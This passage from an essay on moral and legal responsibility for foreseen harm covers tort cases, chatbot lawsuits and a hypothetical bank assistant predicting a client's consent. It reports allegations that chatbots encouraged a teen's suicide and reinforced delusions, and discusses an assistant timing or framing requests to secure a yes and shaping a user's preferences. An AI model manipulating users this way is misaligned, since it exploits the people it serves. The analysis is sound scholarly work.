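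Allen gives an example of how judges can respect that right. A woman with an incurable brain disease planned to travel to Switzerland for an assisted suicide. Her local authority learned of the plan, and the High Court stopped the journey until an expert had checked whether she was able to make the decision. When the expert said she was, the judge lifted the order and said that she alone was responsible for her decision. The adviser could similarly delay Ana's investment for a day or two to make sure she understood it.

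### The therapist's duty to warn

A person can also have a duty to protect someone outside the relationship. In the Tarasoff case, which Naumov and Tao simplified for their logic, Poddar made a threat against Tarasoff, who was easy to identify. His therapist alerted the campus police, who detained him briefly and released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later he killed her.

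In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the Supreme Court of California made an exception to the general rule that people have no duty to control others or to warn those in danger from them. The exception applies to therapists because of their special relationship with their patients. If a therapist concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim or telling the police.

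The campus police also knew about the threat and had held Poddar in custody, but the court found that, unlike his therapists, they had no special relationship with him or Tarasoff that would oblige them to warn her.

Psychiatrists had objected that they are bad at predicting violence and would end up warning people about harmless patients. The majority answered that a therapist need only show the skill normal in the profession, and that the therapists in this case had in fact predicted the danger. Justice Mosk agreed that they had predicted it but rejected the professional standard. He would have limited the duty to therapists who actually foresaw violence, because he doubted that the profession had any reliable standard for judging those who did not. The same disagreement arises over whether "should have known" is enough for premise 1.

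The court decided only that the parents' claim could go ahead. It did not find that a warning would have saved Tarasoff or that the therapists had been careless.

### A choice that the defendant impaired

In February 2008, four months after clearing Kennedy, the Lords decided a case in which an employer had foreseen very little. Thomas Corr did maintenance work at a vehicle factory. In June 1996 a metal panel shot out of a press and hit him on the head. He became severely depressed and killed himself almost six years later. His employer accepted responsibility for the accident but not for his death.

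The employer initially won in the High Court. The judge said Corr had been a happy family man with no psychiatric problems before the accident, and found that nobody could have foreseen in 1996 that he would kill himself. His widow's lawyer relied on a psychiatrist's evidence that between one in six and one in ten people with severe depression kill themselves. The judge called this an argument from hindsight. He also thought Corr had acted deliberately and understood the danger.

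The higher courts disagreed. According to the summary *Corr v IBC Vehicles Ltd*, Lord Bingham, who had also analysed the law in Kennedy's case, held that the suicide was not the voluntary, informed decision of an adult of sound mind. Corr was not insane but not fully responsible, and the employer's carelessness had caused the illness that impaired his judgement. Lord Bingham agreed that the law does not usually make people responsible for protecting one another, but he thought this was no defence for an employer who had damaged an employee's ability to choose.

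Thompsons, a law firm, says that Corr's widow did not have to show that his suicide was foreseeable, because depression was a foreseeable result of the accident. The Lords did not reduce the damages for Corr's part in his own death, although some of them thought a reduction might be right in other cases.

Corr's case makes it harder to explain the rulings by a duty to protect alone. The employer had a duty not to injure Corr, in mind or body, but it had no duty to watch over him as the police had to watch over Lynch. It was liable because Corr's choice was not fully his own, and the employer had caused that. Most of these cases therefore depend on whether the defendant had a duty to guard against the choice and, if not, whether the choice was free and informed enough to break the causal link.

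| Case | What the defendant could expect | Duty to guard against that choice? | Was the choice free? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kennedy* | That Bosque would take the drug | No | Yes | Not guilty |
| *Reeves* | A known risk of suicide | Yes, from custody | Treated as free | Liable for half |
| *Orange* | No known risk of suicide | No | Not decisive | Not liable |
| *Vellino* | Another dangerous escape | No | Yes | Not liable |
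| *Mitchell* | Possible violence by a tenant | No | Not decisive | Not liable |
| *Tarasoff* | A threatened killing | Yes, for the therapists | Not decisive | Claim could proceed |
| *Corr* | Depression, but not suicide | Only a duty not to injure him | Impaired by the injury | Liable |

Only the defendant in *Corr* had to pay, although the defendants in *Vellino* and *Kennedy* had much clearer warning. In a passage the High Court quotes, Lord Rodger said in *Simmons v British Steel* (2004) that a defendant is not liable for unforeseeable kinds of damage, but is not necessarily liable for all foreseeable damage either. An intervening act can end liability even if it was foreseeable.

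### The gambler who asked for a lock

One decision closely resembles Ana's lock case. Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer with a gambling problem, asked the bookmaker William Hill to bar him from betting by telephone for six months. An employee agreed, but the company did not bar him, and Calvert then lost about £2 million. He argued that the company should have known he was an addict and stopped taking his bets.

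In *Calvert v William Hill Credit Ltd* (2008), the High Court found that William Hill had no general duty to protect problem gamblers from their own gambling, even those it could recognise. But by promising to bar Calvert from betting with it, the bookmaker had taken on a limited duty, which it breached. Calvert still lost, because the judge thought he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers if William Hill had kept its promise. The Court of Appeal agreed.

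The first part of the ruling suggests that the terms of Ana's lock matter more than the adviser's forecast. If she had asked the adviser to keep the lock on whatever she said later, lifting it on a bad evening would break a promise meant to protect her from that request. If she could remove the lock at any time, the adviser only did what she asked. Unlike a bookmaker, the adviser also has a professional duty to Ana, because she relies on the adviser's judgement. That duty probably requires a clear warning, but a court would be more reluctant to hold that it requires the adviser to overrule her.

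The second part treats inevitability as a defence for someone who failed to prevent a loss. This is reasonable if the loss was inevitable, but the defence is easy to misuse. Any bookmaker can say that a barred gambler would have bet with another bookmaker, yet the gambler may lose less, or stop sooner, if opening a new account takes some effort.

### The suits over chatbots

Since 2024, families have brought similar claims against companies whose chatbots talked with people who later harmed themselves or others. Most public information about these cases comes from the complaints, which contain the families' allegations.

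In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI service. She alleged that the company had designed a dangerous product and offered it to children. In May 2025 a federal judge refused to dismiss most of her claims, including those for negligence and defective design. The judge had to assume at that stage that her allegations were true, so the ruling did not establish that the chatbot caused the death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury decided the case. The boy's age also matters, because Kennedy's principle protects people who deal with informed adults.

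*Raine v. OpenAI* raises the issue of foresight more directly. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued in California in August 2025 after his suicide. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him, that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, and that no one stepped in. In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that it caused his death and blames his misuse of the product. It also says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

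Both sides can use that last figure. OpenAI can cite the prompts as warnings, much as Ana's adviser could cite having told her the odds. The family can reply that the need to repeat the same advice a hundred times indicated that it was not working. Under the reasoning in *Reeves*, the prompts would be a good defence only if the company owed him no more than a warning. If it had a duty to protect a child in danger, the court would also have to ask whether ending the conversation or alerting someone was a reasonable step.

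State governments make a different argument. Tech Policy Press reported that Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and that eight other state attorneys general followed in October. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages. If the states prove that the company misled people about the risks, the company will find it harder to argue that users knowingly accepted them.

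Other claims involve people harmed by someone else's choice. An estate has sued OpenAI in federal court over the deaths of a Connecticut man and his mother, whom he killed before killing himself. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT had reinforced his paranoid delusions. An April 2026 ruling addressed how the suit should proceed alongside parallel cases, but did not decide what caused the deaths. Nobody can argue that the mother accepted the risk. The claim over the son's death would resemble *Corr* if the evidence showed that the chatbot had made his illness worse, and would be weaker if the chatbot had only failed to detect an illness he already had.

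The claims over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 are closest to *Tarasoff*. OpenAI has acknowledged that it banned the attacker's account for violent content months earlier, and that it did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. Victims' families allege that it should have told them. The company had some kind of warning, but so did the council in *Mitchell* and the campus police who released Poddar, and neither had a duty to pass it on. The families therefore need to show that running the chatbot gave OpenAI a relationship with the attacker more like a therapist's with a patient.

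They may also have to show that it knew who was in danger. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a young offender had said that he would kill a child in his neighbourhood if he was released. The county released him to his mother without warning the police or local parents, and within a day he killed a five-year-old boy. The Supreme Court of California held that the county had no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any particular child. A Canadian court would not have to follow that decision and has good reasons not to. A threat against every child in a neighbourhood is worse than a threat against one, and a call to the police could protect them all even if nobody knew which child he would attack.

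## AI systems as foreseeing parties

Suppose a bank replaces Ana's adviser with an AI assistant, which she uses through the bank's app. A developer trained the assistant's language model. Premises 1 and 2 are true of the assistant only if it can predict Ana's choice and its consequences, and can intervene without unacceptable downsides. Even then, a computer program may not be able to share responsibility, in which case the argument could show only that the developer or the bank does.

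### Predicting one person's answer

If 95 of every 100 clients accept the investment when asked, a program that always predicts "yes" will be right 95% of the time without any information about Ana, but it will be wrong about all five clients who refuse. Predicting Ana's own answer requires telling whether she is one of those five. Researchers have tested language models on predicting both group and individual responses, and a model can predict a group's responses well but its members' responses poorly.

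*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model's predictions about individuals. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants also took a personality test, played economic games for real money and answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. They repeated all three two weeks later. The researchers gave the model varying amounts of information about each person and had it answer 150 survey questions as that person would, without showing it the person's own answers to those questions.

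| Basis for the prediction | Matched the person's answer |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The interview and the survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

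*Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the original 2024 study, simulations based on interviews matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own when asked again. The current version, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, reaches about 92% on this measure (72.8 divided by 79.5) when the model has both the interview and the survey answers. But a program that always gave the most common answer would reach 75%, so the information about each person closed about two thirds of the gap between that method and people's own consistency.

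The results for the economic games are worse, and they are more relevant to Ana. Knowing more about people did not help the model predict what they would do with money. Its average error was 0.29 with the interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempt. The simulated players also maximised their earnings more consistently than real people do. An assistant with this bias would tend to expect Ana to turn down a bad investment that she would accept, and so underestimate the danger.

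Centaur is a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues trained further on about 10 million choices by some 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (*Nature*, 2025). *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) cites it as evidence that such training improves predictions even for new people and new experiments. Binz and colleagues claimed that Centaur could "predict and simulate human behavior in any experiment expressible in language". *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that this claim drew pointed criticism of their methods. Psychology experiments also rarely involve choices that put a person's life savings at risk.

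Several papers from 2026 suggest that predicting individuals is still difficult. Some of them discuss Twin-2K-500, a collection of answers from 2,058 Americans to 500 questions. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) lists its contents, which include personality tests, reasoning problems, economic preferences and a pricing study. A model receives one person's answers and predicts that person's answers to further questions. These "digital twins" have an average accuracy of 71.7%, about 88% of the benchmark set by people's own consistency, but they reproduce only about half of the behavioural effects tested, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*

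Yet *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) cites evidence that the correlation between people and their digital twins is weak. Both findings can be true. If nearly everyone answers a question with 5 or 6 out of 7, a guess of 5 is rarely far off, but it doesn't help predict who will answer 6.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) found the same problem with personality questionnaires, where many of the predictions stayed close to what people in general would answer. GPT-4 did best, though its success was limited. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but getting better at other tasks won't necessarily make them better at this one. *Synthetic Personalities* describes results from the Psych-201 benchmark, in which the later stages of training made models behave less like people, and telling a chat model to play a particular person did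 not improve predictions about individuals.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports that its model correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time in a test on opinion surveys. On average, about 6% of the predicted answers would have had to change to match the real distribution. The model's training data included surveys from the same series, which presumably made the task easier.

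A forecast about a group may be enough for premise 1. If the bank's assistant asks 1,000 clients like Ana, the bank can expect about 950 to agree and 760 to lose their savings, even if it can't identify any of them in advance. A company that knew one in a hundred of its heaters would catch fire could not excuse itself by saying it didn't know which ones. Predictions about individuals matter more for choosing a remedy, because a bank that can't tell the 760 from the others has to warn everyone or no one.

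An assistant in daily use may also have better evidence than a survey. If Ana has approved 190 of the 200 transactions it has asked her about, it can be about 95% sure that she will approve the next one, provided the request is similar. Her record doesn't show whether the investment will fail, so the 80% has to come from information about the investment.

### What an assistant could do

An assistant that expects Ana to make a harmful choice could respond in several ways:

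| Response | How it could help | Cost to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Warn her | She hears the odds before she decides. | It takes a moment, but constant warnings are tiresome. |
| Ask differently | The request no longer comes at a bad moment or makes "yes" the easy answer. | Little if the new wording is neutral. If the assistant words it to get a refusal, it is steering her. |
| Delay | She has a night to reconsider. | She loses control of her money for a while, and may miss a good price. |
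| Decline | The assistant does not make the investment. | She loses a service and has to go elsewhere. |
| Alert someone | A relative or an employee of the bank could step in. | Someone learns what she said in private and may try to overrule her. |

Alerting someone else intrudes on privacy the most, and forecasting errors extend that intrusion to users who are in no danger. Suppose a system monitors 100,000 users for signs that they are about to ruin themselves, and 100 of them are. If it flags 90% of those 100 and 1% of everyone else, it will flag 90 users who are in danger and 999 who are not. Alerting someone about each of them would mean that about 11 out of 12 alerts exposed the private conversation of a user who was not in danger. An on-screen warning would burden the same 1,089 people very little. Premise 2 can therefore be true because the system could have shown a warning, even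 where an alert would be too intrusive. But any such system also has to read what all 100,000 users write, including those it never flags.

The assistant's options also depend on how people built it. A chatbot with no connection to Ana's account can't freeze it, and one with no memory can't notice that she wrote the same thing in a panic yesterday. The developer and the bank decide what access and memory the chatbot has. The model may therefore predict the loss when only they can add a delay or a way to reach a human adviser. If we consider the model, the developer and the bank separately, perhaps none of them both foresaw the loss and could have prevented it.

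### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised a similar worry in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). His argument was roughly:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A machine that learns from experience can come to behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control.
3. The machine itself is not responsible either.
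4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines do.

Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007, partly because he thought that nobody could meaningfully punish a machine.

One reply is that step 1 is too strict if it requires people to predict each thing a machine does. The owner of a dog that bites strangers isn't excused because he didn't know it would bite a particular one. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that a commander can have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does. Sven Nyholm had argued in 2018 that such machines mostly work under people who set their goals, supervise them and can change them, and that we should look for responsibility among those people.

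John Danaher (2022) accepts that there can be responsibility gaps but thinks some are welcome, because handing a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. This is plausible when every option is terrible, but it doesn't fit Ana's case, where a simple warning might have helped.

Ana's case also differs from the ones that worried Matthias, who saw a responsibility gap where people can't foresee what a machine will do. Here the assistant asks clients whether they want to invest, as the bank set it up to do, and the uncertain choice is Ana's. The bank can therefore be responsible in the ordinary way if it knew, or avoided finding out, how such requests usually end. The developer is less directly connected to the loss, since it may know nothing about this investment. The connection would be more direct if it had trained the model to get as many clients as possible to say yes.

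Whether the model could also be to blame depends on what blame requires. By Blomberg's conditions, an assistant arguably controls what it writes, and it can describe both the risk to Ana and why that risk matters morally. It is much less clear whether a language model can feel guilt or indignation, rather than only write about them. A company also chose the model's aims, and it is hard to say whether this counts as manipulation, since parents shape their children's values too. If blame requires moral feelings, there is good reason to doubt that today's models qualify, but they are harder to exclude if it requires only an ability to respond to moral reasons.

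In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, the company asks Claude to use good judgement to avoid being "morally responsible" for acts or content whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. This wording is weak evidence that a model can be responsible. On the web page presenting the document, Anthropic explains that it uses terms normally reserved for humans because it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, and because some human-like qualities may be worth encouraging.

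Whether the model is blameworthy makes only a limited difference to the developer and the bank. Blame does not come in a fixed amount, so a blameworthy model would not make either company less blameworthy. A model also has no money, so any compensation has to come from people or companies. Anthropic seems to expect this, since it asks Claude to weigh the legal, financial and reputational harms that the company could suffer because of something Claude did.

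### Forecasts that nobody reads

When a human adviser predicts that Ana will lose her savings, at least one person knows of the prediction. An AI assistant's forecast may be stored in a file that nobody opens, or may exist only for an instant during a calculation. Whether the bank foresaw the loss then depends on what it did with the forecast.

Suppose the app uses the forecast to choose the evening when Ana is most likely to agree. The bank can't plead ignorance, even if no employee has ever seen her name. The bank is like an adviser who tells a secretary to call each client when they are weakest and not to bother him with the details.

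If the app stores the forecast and nobody looks at it, the reason matters. A bank is wilfully blind if it avoids the file because it suspects the contents are embarrassing, but it has a much better reason if it has promised its clients that no employee will read their conversations. Even then, software can display a warning when a forecast passes a certain level, without any employee reading the conversations. So in the suits over chatbots, too, what a company had its software do with a flagged message may matter more morally than whether an employee saw it.

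The bank may also have no forecast because nobody asked the model for one, although it could have produced one in seconds. The bank is then like the adviser who did not know but should have, so the case against it has to rest on a duty to find out. That duty becomes harder to deny as forecasts become easier to produce. But a duty to forecast every client's mistakes would require the bank to watch every client all the time, which most people would not want. The duty is most reasonable when the bank is about to act on a client's savings and can make the forecast from information it already holds for that purpose.

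### Anthropic on harm through other people's choices

Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that its models may not always live up to it. In the January 2026 text, Anthropic considers harm Claude does directly to be usually worse than harm it only makes easier and that comes about "via the free actions of a third party". Anthropic also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does unasked than for what it does on request.

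Anthropic illustrates this with two comparisons. A financial adviser who moves clients' money into bad investments without being told to is more culpable than one who does so on their instructions. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to someone who later breaks into one. Anthropic adds that all four may have behaved wrongly.

Both advisers move the money themselves, as in Ana's consent case, but only one does so on the client's instruction. The locksmiths differ because another person's free act comes between the class and the burglary. Anthropic treats each difference as reducing blame but not removing it. Its view of enabling is therefore similar to Barry and Øverland's, and it does not accept the voluntary intervention principle as a moral rule.

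Anthropic also lists factors that affect how heavily Claude should weigh a possible harm. They include how probable and severe the harm is, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, and whether Claude would be its proximate cause, although it is "not good to be a distal cause" either. Because probability counts, the more confident Claude is that a user will misuse its help, the stronger its reason not to give it. Another factor is how much difference Claude's help would make, which may be little if the information is freely available. Considering this is sensible for common knowledge, but an assistant could misuse it as Gardner's arms dealer does when he says that his customers would only buy elsewhere.

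Anthropic thinks that if a user lies to get help, at least part of the responsibility for any harm "shifts" to the user. A model that reasonably believed the lie is less responsible because it had less reason to expect harm. This reasoning doesn't depend on the pie model of blame, although the word "shifts" suggests that model.

For risks that people take on themselves, Anthropic also treats consent as one factor among others. If someone chooses a legal but very dangerous activity or a risky venture, Claude can express concern but should respect their decision. In the form case, Claude could tell Ana the odds and still give her the form. If it declined, it should say so openly so that she could go elsewhere. This approach is close to Feinberg's view, with extra care for vulnerable users. When someone's life is at risk, Claude should always give basic safety information or refer the user to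 emergency services, even if the business deploying it has instructed otherwise. This requirement resembles a duty to warn more than a duty to protect.

Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them. Some requests are too dangerous to help with even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most of the users mean harm, because the answer would let them do little harm. This method suits a system that can't easily tell one user from another. It can still take account of what Ana has said, because the imagined users all share her context. If she has mentioned that she can't afford to lose the money, Claude should think about 1,000 people who have mentioned it too.

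### OpenAI on instructions and predicted decisions

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) lists, as one of the main risks, that an assistant might cause harm "by simply following user or developer instructions". Its examples are giving instructions for self-harm and advice that helps a user commit violence. OpenAI therefore does not assume that a user's free choice breaks the link between the assistant and the harm.

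OpenAI relies more on rules than Anthropic, which asks Claude to weigh many factors. OpenAI wants its model to obey instructions unless they fall into specific categories that require it to refuse or give a safer answer. If two of the most basic rules conflict, the model should default to inaction, which makes most sense if doing harm is worse than allowing it. Anthropic, by contrast, warns Claude never to assume that an unhelpful response is safe.

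OpenAI replaced this version on 29 October 2026 with one organised around five values (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Minimising harm now includes taking account of the "foreseeable consequences" of the model's actions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another value is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), reports a new note that the model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly, so it can't avoid a prohibition by having someone else carry out the last step.

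The new version also covers predictions about what a user will decide. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI gives the example of a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model can point this out and help the user think it over, but it should not act on a forecast of the user's choice as if it were "a decision the user has already made". Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's position as being that the model should warn people when they are being foolish and then let them go ahead.

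On this view, consent has to be an actual decision, as Simons also thought. An assistant that is 95% sure Ana would agree must still ask her before investing her money. It also must not refuse her just because it predicts she would change her mind if she thought about it longer. It can give her the odds, suggest that she wait until morning, and then ask.

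## Whether a consent that an AI foresaw shifts responsibility away from it

Suppose the bank's assistant asks Ana whether it should invest her savings. Before asking, it estimated a 95% chance that she would agree and an 80% chance that she would then lose everything. She agrees, the assistant invests the money, and she loses it all. When she complains, the bank replies that she agreed. If a program can't be responsible for anything, the same questions arise about the bank that runs it.

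Recent writing on consent and AI mostly concerns other problems. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that people can consent to a model being trained on their data, but can't meaningfully consent to everything the model might later produce from it. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* discusses software that accepts terms on a person's behalf. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is more relevant, because it gives an AI agent the ultimate responsibility to shield its user from harm, yet holds that responsibility for safe use passes to the user once the user has agreed. Philosophers and lawyers seem to have barely discussed whether that responsibility still passes if the agent already knew what the user would say. The arguments about Ana's yes therefore apply general theories of consent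 and responsibility to a new kind of case.

### The argument from validity

The bank can defend itself like this:

1. Whether consent is valid depends on what the person who gives it knows, and on how free and capable she is.
2. A prediction changes none of these.
3. So a predicted yes is as valid as any other.
4. Valid consent shifts responsibility from the person who asks to the person who agrees.
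5. So a predicted yes shifts it too.

Premise 2 looks secure as long as the forecast stays secret. Suppose two women have the same savings, knowledge and wishes, and identical assistants ask them the same question in the same words, except that one assistant has a forecast in its memory and the other has none. If both women say yes, it would be strange if only one of them had consented.

Premise 1 leaves out the party that receives the consent. Renzo (2022) argues in *Defective Normative Powers* that, in the ideal case, this party must respond to what the other person has actually decided. He discusses a case from Mollie Gerver in which a hurricane threatens a man's porch while he is abroad. His neighbour Katya can save it only by entering his property, and she infers from what people generally want that he has decided to let her. Renzo thinks she may well be right to go in, but that the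 man's consent isn't the reason, because she would have drawn the same inference if he had decided on a whim to keep her out. Renzo holds this view even if such inferences would be more accurate in the long run than looking for signs of each decision, because he thinks we should respect people's decisions, including out-of-character ones.

Suppose the assistant is so confident Ana will say yes that it will place the order at noon whatever she says. She says yes at eleven, and her answer is free and informed, but it makes no difference to what the assistant does. Renzo calls such consent "defective". It can still release the other party from a duty, but that party still owes something, such as an explanation, an apology or compensation. An assistant that would have stopped if she had said no doesn't have this problem, however good its forecast was. So premise 1 needs the extra condition that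 the asker acts on the answer, which an assistant can meet even if it predicted the answer.

Another challenge to premise 1 concerns where Ana's wishes came from. In *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who gives away an ornament because a bullying family punished them whenever they wanted anything for themselves. The wish to give is now genuine, and the giver endorses it. Pettigrew still thinks taking the ornament would be somewhat wrong, because the threat of punishment left the giver little room to form any other preference. He contrasts this with Holt, who never wanted children and has one only because of unjust pressure from society and a partner. Looking after the child changes how Holt sees parenthood. If Holt later agrees to a second child, Pettigrew considers that consent fully effective, because the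 new preference came from paying attention to parenthood itself.

An assistant that had spent a year showing Ana only the investors who got rich would have given her a taste for risk without giving her what she needed to question it. A practice account in which she lost pretend money every week would be more like Holt's experience. Pettigrew's account covers preferences that people form under unjust social pressure, and it isn't clear that one bank's app exerts enough pressure to count. But if he is right, it isn't enough to ask what Ana knows and whether anyone is forcing her today. The objection is still to shaping her wishes rather than predicting them, since a stranger who had read her diary could make the same forecast without having helped to form them.

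### The argument from certainty

Ana can reply that the assistant had already made the decision:

1. The assistant was sure that Ana would say yes if it asked.
2. Someone who is sure of the answer to a question decides the result by asking it.
3. Whoever decides a result is responsible for it.
4. An answer that the asker was counting on can't take that responsibility away.
5. So Ana's yes doesn't shift responsibility from the assistant.

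Blomberg supports something like premise 2 when he discusses Diana, a being who foresees a murder thirty years ahead. He writes that her knowledge lets her "settle" that it happens. He also quotes the philosopher David Lewis, who was inclined to say that someone much better than himself at predicting fragile chains of events could kill in ways he could not. The man who fires Bullet Bill has the same kind of power. A good enough predictor could likewise ruin people with questions that would be harmless gambles for anyone else to ask.

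Premise 1 is false as stated, since 95% leaves room for a refusal, but this weakens the argument only a little. The larger problem is with premise 2, because deciding whether a question comes up is different from deciding how someone answers it. A host who offers coffee to a friend who never refuses it knows that the friend will drink it. The friend still decides to have it, and the host can be so sure only because of what the friend likes. Likewise, the forecast about Ana was 95% because of what she wanted, and it would have been lower if she had been more cautious.

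*Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, offers a stronger version of Ana's reply. It argues that however well informed a user is, agreeing "cannot be consent if the decision was not truly theirs to begin with". But it is concerned with machines that steer people towards particular decisions, partly in ways they don't notice. The decision may not be Ana's if an assistant steers her to a yes, but the quotation doesn't support her if the assistant only foresees that she will agree.

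Foresight gives an asker more power when there are many people to choose from. Suppose that 400 of the bank's 1,000 clients would accept the investment, and that the assistant will ask 400 people. If it picks them at random, about 160 will agree and 128 will lose their savings. If it can tell who would agree, it can ask those 400, and 320 will lose their savings, two and a half times as many. Each client's consent is as valid as it would have been without the forecast, so the extra harm must count against the bank's decision about whom to ask.

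### The act, the asking and the outcome

In both arguments, responsibility is a single thing that either moves to Ana or stays with the assistant. But the assistant's asking, its investing, and the loss are three separate things for which someone might be responsible.

Ana's consent matters most for the investment itself. If it was valid, the assistant had her permission to move her money. She too may have become responsible for the investment. Blomberg reports David Atenasio's view that a person can become responsible for another's act by authorising the other to act on her behalf, which is roughly what Ana did. This adds to her responsibility without reducing the assistant's. The assistant still has to answer for making the investment, but it can answer that she allowed it.

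Ana's consent can't justify the request in the same way, because the request came first. Renzo argues that nobody can consent to something another person has already done, because otherwise an act's permissibility could change at any time afterwards and nobody could use it to guide their conduct. Unless Ana agreed beforehand to receive such offers, for instance by telling the app to suggest risky investments, the assistant or the bank has to justify the request without relying on her answer. That is usually easy, since most questions do no harm, but it is harder when the asker estimates a 76% chance that the question will end in ruin.

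Ana and the assistant can both be responsible for the loss, just as Ana and a human adviser could be. Whether she has a complaint depends on whether the assistant wronged her, either by investing or by asking for her consent.

### Five cases

In the first case, the forecast is the only suspicious feature, so its effect can be seen on its own. Each of the other cases adds one feature to the first.

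- Bare forecast: Ana knows the odds, nobody is hurrying her, and the assistant asks in plain words. The bank sells it as a tool for placing orders, not as an adviser. It would not invest if she refused.
- Missing fact: The assistant knows that Ana couldn't withdraw any remaining money for ten years. She doesn't know this.
- Chosen moment: The assistant picks the wording and the evening that it expects to produce a yes.
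- Foreseen regret: The assistant expects that Ana will later wish she had refused.
- Duty to protect: The bank has promised her that the assistant will look after her savings.

| Case | Doing, allowing and enabling | Intervening choice | Complicity | Volenti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare forecast | The assistant does harm, with permission | Her yes separates the asking from the loss | No wrong to take part in | Investing does not wrong her |
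| Missing fact | It does harm, and can't rely on her permission | Her yes separates nothing, because she is uninformed | People who helped to hide the fact may be accomplices | The assistant can't rely on her consent |
| Chosen moment | It does harm, and her permission is in doubt | Her yes probably separates them, unless the assistant deceived or pressed her | Designers may be accomplices if the request wronged her | Philosophers disagree |
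| Foreseen regret | It does harm, with permission | Her yes separates the asking from the loss | No wrong to take part in | Investing does not wrong her |
| Duty to protect | It does harm with permission, but also fails to protect her | Her yes separates nothing if the duty covers this choice | People who helped to breach the duty may be accomplices | Her consent covers the money, but not the duty of care |

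The assistant makes the investment itself, so it does harm rather than allows it, whatever it foresees. An account of doing and allowing therefore needs volenti, the principle that a person isn't wronged by what they consent to, to determine whether Ana permitted the harm. If the assistant only handed her a form, the entry in the table would instead be "depends on the role of Ana's choice", as it was for the human adviser.

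The column on intervening choice is less settled than it looks. Ana's yes comes after the question but before the investment. When a human adviser invests her money, the adviser's free act comes last. If the assistant is only a tool, the last free choice is Ana's, and the voluntary intervention principle would clear the bank of all responsibility in the Bare forecast case. The bank could then improve its defence by replacing its advisers with software. That is hard to accept, since the bank wrote the software that turns a yes into an investment order. This is another reason to doubt that the sequence of free choices determines who is responsible.

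Complicity matters little here, because Ana wrongs nobody by risking her own money. It becomes relevant only if the request or the investment wrongs her and other people knowingly helped. But if a program can't commit a wrong, those people have wronged her themselves through the program and aren't its accomplices.

### Facts that would have changed her mind

In the Missing fact case, Ana's yes does not shift responsibility away from the assistant on any of the accounts. But an AI system will always know many things that a user doesn't, and consent would be impossible if every one of them invalidated it. *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent* (2024) argues that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed if institutions protect people's autonomy in other ways. For instance, if a rule banned ten-year lock-ins, Ana would not need to check for one.

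An assistant that can predict her choice can also find out which facts matter to her, by estimating the chance that she would agree without hearing about the lock-in and the chance that she would agree after hearing about it. If the figures are 95% and 20%, the assistant can hardly claim that the lock-in was a minor detail. If they are 95% and 94%, leaving it out probably made no difference, although the assistant could easily have told her anyway.

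### Wording that gets a yes

The Chosen moment case divides philosophers most. "You have a one in five chance of keeping your savings" and "you have a four in five chance of losing them" give Ana the same information, but she may consent after hearing one and refuse after hearing the other. Psychologists call this a framing effect.

*Framing Effects Do Not Undermine Consent* argues that such consent is valid, using the example of a furniture salesman. He truthfully tells a customer that 90% of couches of a certain kind last over five years, because he knows that she is less likely to buy one if he says that 10% don't. She buys one. He has not lied to her, threatened her or withheld anything about the couch, and it seems plain that she consented. People also agree to things for trivial reasons all the time. If a customer orders a salad but would have ordered steak had the waiter mentioned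 it, the waiter should still bring the salad.

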